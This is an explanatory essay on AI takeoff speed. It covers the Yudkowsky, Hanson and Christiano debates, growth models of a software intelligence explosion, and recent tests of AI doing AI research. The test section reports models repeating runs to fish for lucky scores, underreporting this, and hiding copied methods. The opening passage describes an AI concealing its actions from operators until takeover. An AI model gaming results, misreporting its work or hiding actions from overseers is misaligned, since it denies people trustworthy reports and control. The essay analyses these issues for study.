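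Yudkowsky is right that such steps are possible. But Christiano's argument is about how people search, and it can hold even if some small changes have large effects. If thousands of developers test every model and sell whatever works, they will probably find many partly general systems on the way. Christiano's argument is weaker where the world itself has thresholds. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to behave well until it can hide everything, so a small gain in skill could cause a large change in behaviour.

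### After AlphaGo Zero and ChatGPT

In October 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Within three days it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky thought this counted against Hanson, because the program played better without using any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Hanson answered that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that did particular jobs, such as sorting lists, better than people, and that these tools together had never come close to human-level AI.

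Go is an unusually easy case for self-teaching because a program can play millions of games and the rules always determine who won. AlphaGo Zero showed that an AI can sometimes produce its own content, but only where practice is easy to repeat and results can be scored without error.

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that the original AlphaGo had broken the trend in computer Go despite containing very little new technology. He was less impressed by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He thought it had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", covering a wide range of problems without being as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee. He accepted that this kind of AI might follow a somewhat more gradual path, but still expected developers to find something deeper. Later language models became much more capable through larger training runs and better methods, without an obvious single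 step from shallow to deep generality.

Hanson still thought a foom unlikely after ChatGPT made language models famous. In 2023 he argued that a foom would require one AI to find a way of improving itself that was far better than other developers' methods and worked for a very wide range of tasks. Its owners would also have to fail to notice.

### How gradual progress can still be fast

Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his reply about evolution, notes that his continuous takeoff would still be much faster than any mainstream view implies.

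*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains how AI can advance steadily and still transform the economy suddenly. Divide the economy into a small part that AI drives and a large part that it doesn't. Suppose AI starts at 0.1% of world output and grows by the same multiple every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total growth is then:

| Year | If the AI part triples each year | If it quadruples each year |
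|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 19% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% |
| 6 | 37% | 142% |
| 7 | 78% | 233% |
| 8 | 129% | 279% |

AI grows at a constant rate in both columns, so neither contains a breakthrough. For the first three years, people looking only at total output would notice little unusual. By Christiano's definition, though, the takeoff is slow if AI triples each year, because output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if AI quadruples each year, because output then grows by only about two thirds in the equivalent four years.

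History mostly supports a gradual build-up. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates for such early dates are very rough.

In November 2026 Christiano opened a series of three lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he used "takeover" to mean AI systems making the important decisions on Earth, with people no more able to stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He also saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

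He gave more figures in an interview a week later, stressing that he spoke as a private citizen. He thought the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

Christiano hadn't adopted Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI emerging suddenly from a small project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's main short-term worry was that companies are automating AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of work on it. This is recursive self-improvement, but it happens in large companies and involves many people and AIs.

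Weaker but useful systems came first, as Christiano predicted in 2018, but they haven't yet had the economic effect he expected. World output has not come close to doubling in the last four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, even though the technology had improved gradually.

The trading firm Jane Street, which hosted a live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011, arranged a new panel on the question for October 2026. Two of the people it invited, the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, also discussed it on a podcast in November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they agreed more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, which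 Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

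## The assumptions that decide takeoff speed

People in these debates often disagreed about takeoff because they had different projects in mind. Set side by side, the cases differ in almost everything a project can vary:

| Case | Hardware needed | Team | Method | Starting level | What feeds back into what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO, early 1980s | Research computers of the day | One main author | Hand-written heuristics that edit each other | Far below human | Heuristics into better heuristics |
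| Moravec's forecast, 1991–2000 | 100 million MIPS for human level | A whole robot industry | Commercial robots, improved in small steps | Lizard | Sales into better robots; after human level, robots into robot design |
| Doubling series, 1996 | A computer as powerful as a brain | Not specified | Not specified | Human researcher | Faster computers into faster research on computers |
| Yudkowsky's jumps, 1998 | A tenth of a brain to 100 brains | A "Manhattan Project" | Hand-written code | Below human, but good at programming | Intelligence into more efficient code |
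| Hardware estimates, 1999 | A cluster in 2010 or a supercomputer in 2020 | Not specified | Mostly hand-written code | Below human | Better code into spare computing power |
| Leitl's evolved AI, 1998–2002 | Enough to test a great many candidates | As few experts as possible | Artificial evolution | Small programs that modify other programs | Better mutation into faster evolution |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | A supercomputer for a few days | A small private team | Hand-written code | Below human | The AI into its own design |
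| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Modest at first, then other people's computers | One project with a small lead | Deep insights into architecture | Able to do AI theory | Every part of the design process into itself |
| Hanson, 2008 | Not central | Most of the world economy | Many small insights and a lot of content | Ordinary tools | Tools and ideas into each other, across the economy |

Hardware and team size mostly determine who can start and when. The speed of takeoff after that depends on how much AI contributes to its own improvement. Moravec's robots bring in the money to develop their successors long before they can design them, so human engineers set the pace until about 2040. In the doubling series, the computers do all the research from the start. Yudkowsky's seed AI falls in between because it improves its own code while people still do most of the other work.

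### One equation for all of them

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it advances. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI. Leaving out computing power for the moment, their law is:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, which covers everything except the hardware, from training methods and data to scaffolding. Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. L is the research effort and k sets the overall pace. The other two constants decide the shape of the curve:

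- λ is the return to more research effort. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, λ is 1. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. At 0, they never get harder.

When people do the research, L is the number of people. Once AI does all of it, better software means more research effort, so L grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes:

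dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If we define r = λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above 1, is exponential when r is 1, and slows down when r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes two years. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and the time they take depends enormously on r:

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
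|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Infinite | 50% as long | 4 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 71% as long | 6.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The same | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Twice as long | About 2,000 years |

The first row is Yudkowsky's premise of 1996. The other rows cover most of what he and Hanson argued about in 1998. In Hanson's scenario, an AI works through a list of ideas, and r is about 2, 1 or 0.7 if the work needed for the next idea grows by 5%, 10% or 15% with each success. His convex growth corresponds to r above 1 and his concave growth to r below 1. Yudkowsky's bottlenecks are levels of A where r is low, so r has to vary with A to represent them. Past the Transcend Point, r stays high enough to keep the loop going.

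A low λ makes these differences much smaller. Davidson and Houlden's middle assumptions, which allow for duplicated work and the need to run experiments, are equivalent to a λ of 0.3. Ten doublings then take 13 years if r is 2 and 61 years if r is 0.5, compared with 6.6 and about 2,000 years when λ is 1. So progress that nearly stops when λ is 1 may only slow gradually when λ is lower.

Whether takeoff is hard or soft is also separate from whether progress accelerates. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes two years, the equation reaches infinity after 6.8 years, but takeoff is soft for nearly all of that time. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe the opposite case, in which r is only 0.7 but AI researchers are so numerous that the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout,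 yet the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. They estimate that the best AI systems were already improving at roughly this rate in 2025, though with the help of more and better hardware each year.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has to wait for AI to take over research to estimate r. If software doubles r times whenever the total research effort so far doubles, researchers can look at how fast a field has grown and how fast its programs have improved. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates, mostly by Epoch AI. The final column applies the example above to each one, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of two years:

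| Field | Central estimate of r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 49 years |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 15 years |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 9.6 years |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | 8.1 years |
| Solving logic puzzles of the SAT type | 3.5 | 5.1 years |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 4.9 years |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4, even assuming that the number of people publishing papers is a good measure of research effort. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computing degrees. Hardware has an even higher r. Davidson's earlier estimates were about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware over a longer period,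 though he may have credited research with gains that came from practice and larger factories. The chip data from Bloom and colleagues, in which research effort rose eighteenfold over about twenty doublings, also gives roughly 5.

These estimates are for efficiency alone. Better training methods also make models more capable, as do changes made after training, such as scaffolding. Eth and Davidson therefore put r at about 1 to 4, with a lot of uncertainty. But all the data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so they lowered the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stays the same.

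Five months later, Davidson and Houlden made each of the adjustments explicit:

| Step | r after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Scaffolding and other improvements after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

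The first two adjustments nearly triple the starting estimate, and the next three bring it to slightly below where it began. Only the starting estimate comes directly from data on research effort and results, and several of the adjustments are judgements. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 60% chance that progress would speed up after AI takes over the research, but this follows almost entirely from their choice of range, since about 58% of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they used.

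They also assume that r falls steadily as software improves, and reaches zero when no better software is possible for the hardware. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. They put the limit at 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can do all AI research, so progress would accelerate for roughly the first one to three factors of ten, then continue at a slowing pace.

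According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical and doubt that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion for more than one factor of ten. Other critics thought the model too cautious. In comments on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Lukas Finnveden and others argued that the limits are much more uncertain than the range suggests, which should make very dramatic explosions more likely. One of the paper's authors replied that this was "totally fair".

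Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values. They assumed that the arrival of AI researchers would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with 8 in the middle. An eightfold speed-up would shorten the recent doubling time from three months to 11 days. The model gave about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Their middle case is therefore a hard takeoff by most definitions, but much slower than the days or hours that Yudkowsky thought possible.

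### Whether a shortage of experiments stops the loop

In 1998, Max More expected that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments. In AI research, the wait is mostly for computing power, because researchers usually test a training method by training a model with it. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips, so each researcher would get very few.

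Davidson and Houlden include this by making research depend on both labour and computing power. In their middle case the two count equally, so a hundred times as much labour with the same chips produces only ten times as much research. Their formula assumes that labour can keep replacing chips at the same rate indefinitely, which they call an important assumption and which is hard to defend at the extremes. If testing each idea takes a certain amount of computing power, then beyond some point extra researchers would just be waiting for chips and wouldn't speed up research.

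There is a little survey evidence on how much AI researchers depend on computing power. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff, asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, and they estimated about 40%. A model that weights labour and computing power equally implies a slowdown of 68%. The researchers therefore thought they could adapt better than the model assumes, though most of them have probably never had to work with so little computing power.

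Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think the loop could continue on fixed hardware:

- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper too. If a better method lets a laptop train a model that once needed a data centre, anyone with a laptop can run that experiment.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
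- A huge supply of labour could make each experiment more informative, by finding bugs beforehand and stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear.
- Research could shift towards scaffolding and prompting, which need little computing power.

The argument that more efficient software allows more experiments holds only if the experiments stay the same size. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many tests on small models, so its supply of experiments grows along with A and the loop continues. But if only tests on models close in size to the best ones are informative, the company will use the extra efficiency to make its test models bigger and will run no more experiments than before. Eth and Davidson themselves point out that when the best system is the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, researchers may not learn much from an experiment on a GPT-3.

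Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 4 to 3 to account for computing power no longer growing. Their formula, taken literally, implies a bigger reduction. If labour and computing power count equally, and computing power has grown at least as fast as the number of researchers, stopping its growth would cut r to 2 or less. Their remaining adjustments would then bring r to about 0.8, and progress would slow down from the start. They avoid this result by arguing that the number of experiments near the size of the best models hasn't been growing anyway, so researchers would lose little if computing power stopped growing. That is plausible, but whether their estimate implies an explosion or a slowdown then depends on a judgement about which experiments matter.

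New models also take time to train. If each run always takes two months, progress can't speed up without limit. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into 8 months if the figure is 75%. In a separate analysis, Davidson estimated that retraining would make the time from the first fully automated research to superhuman AI up to three times as long. Retraining delays an explosion without preventing it, provided that r stays above 1 after developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs.

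Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, if the hardware stays the same and people don't intervene.

### Tests of AI doing AI research

The second form of the equation applies only if AI does all the research. When people still do some of it, they hold up the rest. Eth and Davidson give the example of AI that can do 95% of the tasks. The human researchers can then put all their time into the other 5%, which get 20 times as much attention as before. After this large one-time gain, further improvement in the AI's own tasks adds little until AI can do the human tasks as well.

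Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A few recent experiments have tested AI on the hardest part, coming up with a new idea and making it work.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye tested whether AI models could match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, is a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of processor time each, and no internet access. The models had to think of a technique, program it, test it and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

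GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Generous scoring would give Sol 35%, but its technique made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied older methods it had already learned.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs so that one would score well by luck. Fable 5 described these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. This makes a fast loop harder to achieve, because a person has to check every result before anyone can build on it. Lenat had a similar problem with H59, the EURISKO heuristic that put its own name on other heuristics' discoveries.

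GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were released later, had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither fully solved the task. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method, got several bad results and abandoned it. The task was therefore difficult partly because carrying out an idea was hard, as well as having one.

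In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues used a different test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, so the answers were not available to any model. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both.

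One invention and two papers are a small sample, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models have been improving. But the same weakness appeared in both tests. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on two case studies of this kind, notes that most earlier tests used narrow tasks with easily verified results, and that agents now make progress on many of those tasks.

The results on such narrow tasks are much better. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites an AI system that wrote chip-level code, used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, that ran more than 15% better than the best human versions. Experts said the AI system used much the same strategy as the best people but executed it better. The post contrasts this with deeper contributions to a public contest to train a small language model quickly, such as Muon, a new training method that participants developed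 in 2024 and that cut training time by 21%.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the evaluation group METR, also measured how much AI helps people. Participants were randomly assigned a model and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model alone. The study used a single task with a clear score, so it fits the pattern of AI doing best where success is easy to measure.

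These tests may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. For now, L doesn't grow in proportion to A, because although AI adds a great deal of engineering labour, people still supply many of the ideas and do most of the checking.

### Two views from November 2026

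On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then keep a team of the world's best people. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

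Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, so that a year's worth took about seven months. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

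They then extended several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Continuing recent progress in a straight line gave a date by the end of 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to cases that matched a speed-up of 1.7, gave February 2027. Most of the simpler methods left out further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

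All of this depends heavily on METR's figure for one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors. Their forecast dates have also shifted. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Yet in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

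A speed-up of 1.7 doesn't show what r is either. AI that helps with programming can raise the pace of research once, even if each later improvement is harder to find. Estimating r requires knowing whether the gains from each generation of AI researchers lead to the next generation sooner, and companies have only just begun to publish figures that might help.

On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended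 ones.

The two groups differ partly because they are forecasting different things. The equation and the AI Futures Project's dates are about research inside AI companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write mostly about what happens outside them, where a hospital or a government department may need years to change how it works. In 1998, More made a similar argument. Both groups could be right if companies developed superhuman AI in 2027 and most of the world took another decade to reorganise around it.

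They do conflict over whether AI will close the chasm between its skill at tasks with clear scores and its skill at choosing questions and judging results. If AI keeps improving quickly at the first and slowly at the second, AI research will still need people and the 2027 dates will be wrong. If the chasm closes, people will have little left to do in AI research. The tests by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues support Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's account of AI's abilities in mid-2026, but METR's estimate suggests that progress can speed up considerably even while the chasm remains.

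### What the equation leaves out

The equation produces smooth curves, so it cannot represent the sudden jumps that Yudkowsky expected. If an AI discovered a completely different way to build minds, A might rise a hundredfold in a week, whatever r had been before. A hardware overhang would make such a jump larger. Davidson and Houlden say that their model ignores this possibility and the opposite one, that present methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research. They therefore expect it to underestimate the chance of both very fast and very slow outcomes.

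New hardware is missing too. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops. In the first, AI improves only its software; in the second, it also designs better chips; and in the third, the "full-stack" loop, it makes the chips as well, which involves factories, robots and power supplies. The two loops that include hardware might start more gradually, but they could still become very fast, and they could continue if the software loop stalled. An r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. It would make an early one less likely and, because chip factories are hard to hide, give people more time to see one coming.

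The equation also has a single A, as though the world contained one AI project. Hanson and Yudkowsky's main disagreement in 2008 was about what happens when there are several. Suppose two teams follow exactly the same curve, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of two years, but one team starts three months later and neither can copy the other:

| r | Leader's advantage when the second team starts | Leader's advantage after its ten doublings |
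|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 4.7 times as good |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 13% | About 0.01% |

The gap in time is always three months. When progress accelerates, the leader advances further in each three-month period, so a small lead becomes a large one. When progress slows, the second team nearly catches up. Yudkowsky's expectation that one project would outmatch the rest therefore depends on r being above 1, as well as on the speed of takeoff. It also depends on the leader's methods not leaking.

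Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, since it needs only the chips that the leader already has. They expect a full-stack explosion to spread power more widely because it would depend on suppliers in many countries and industries.
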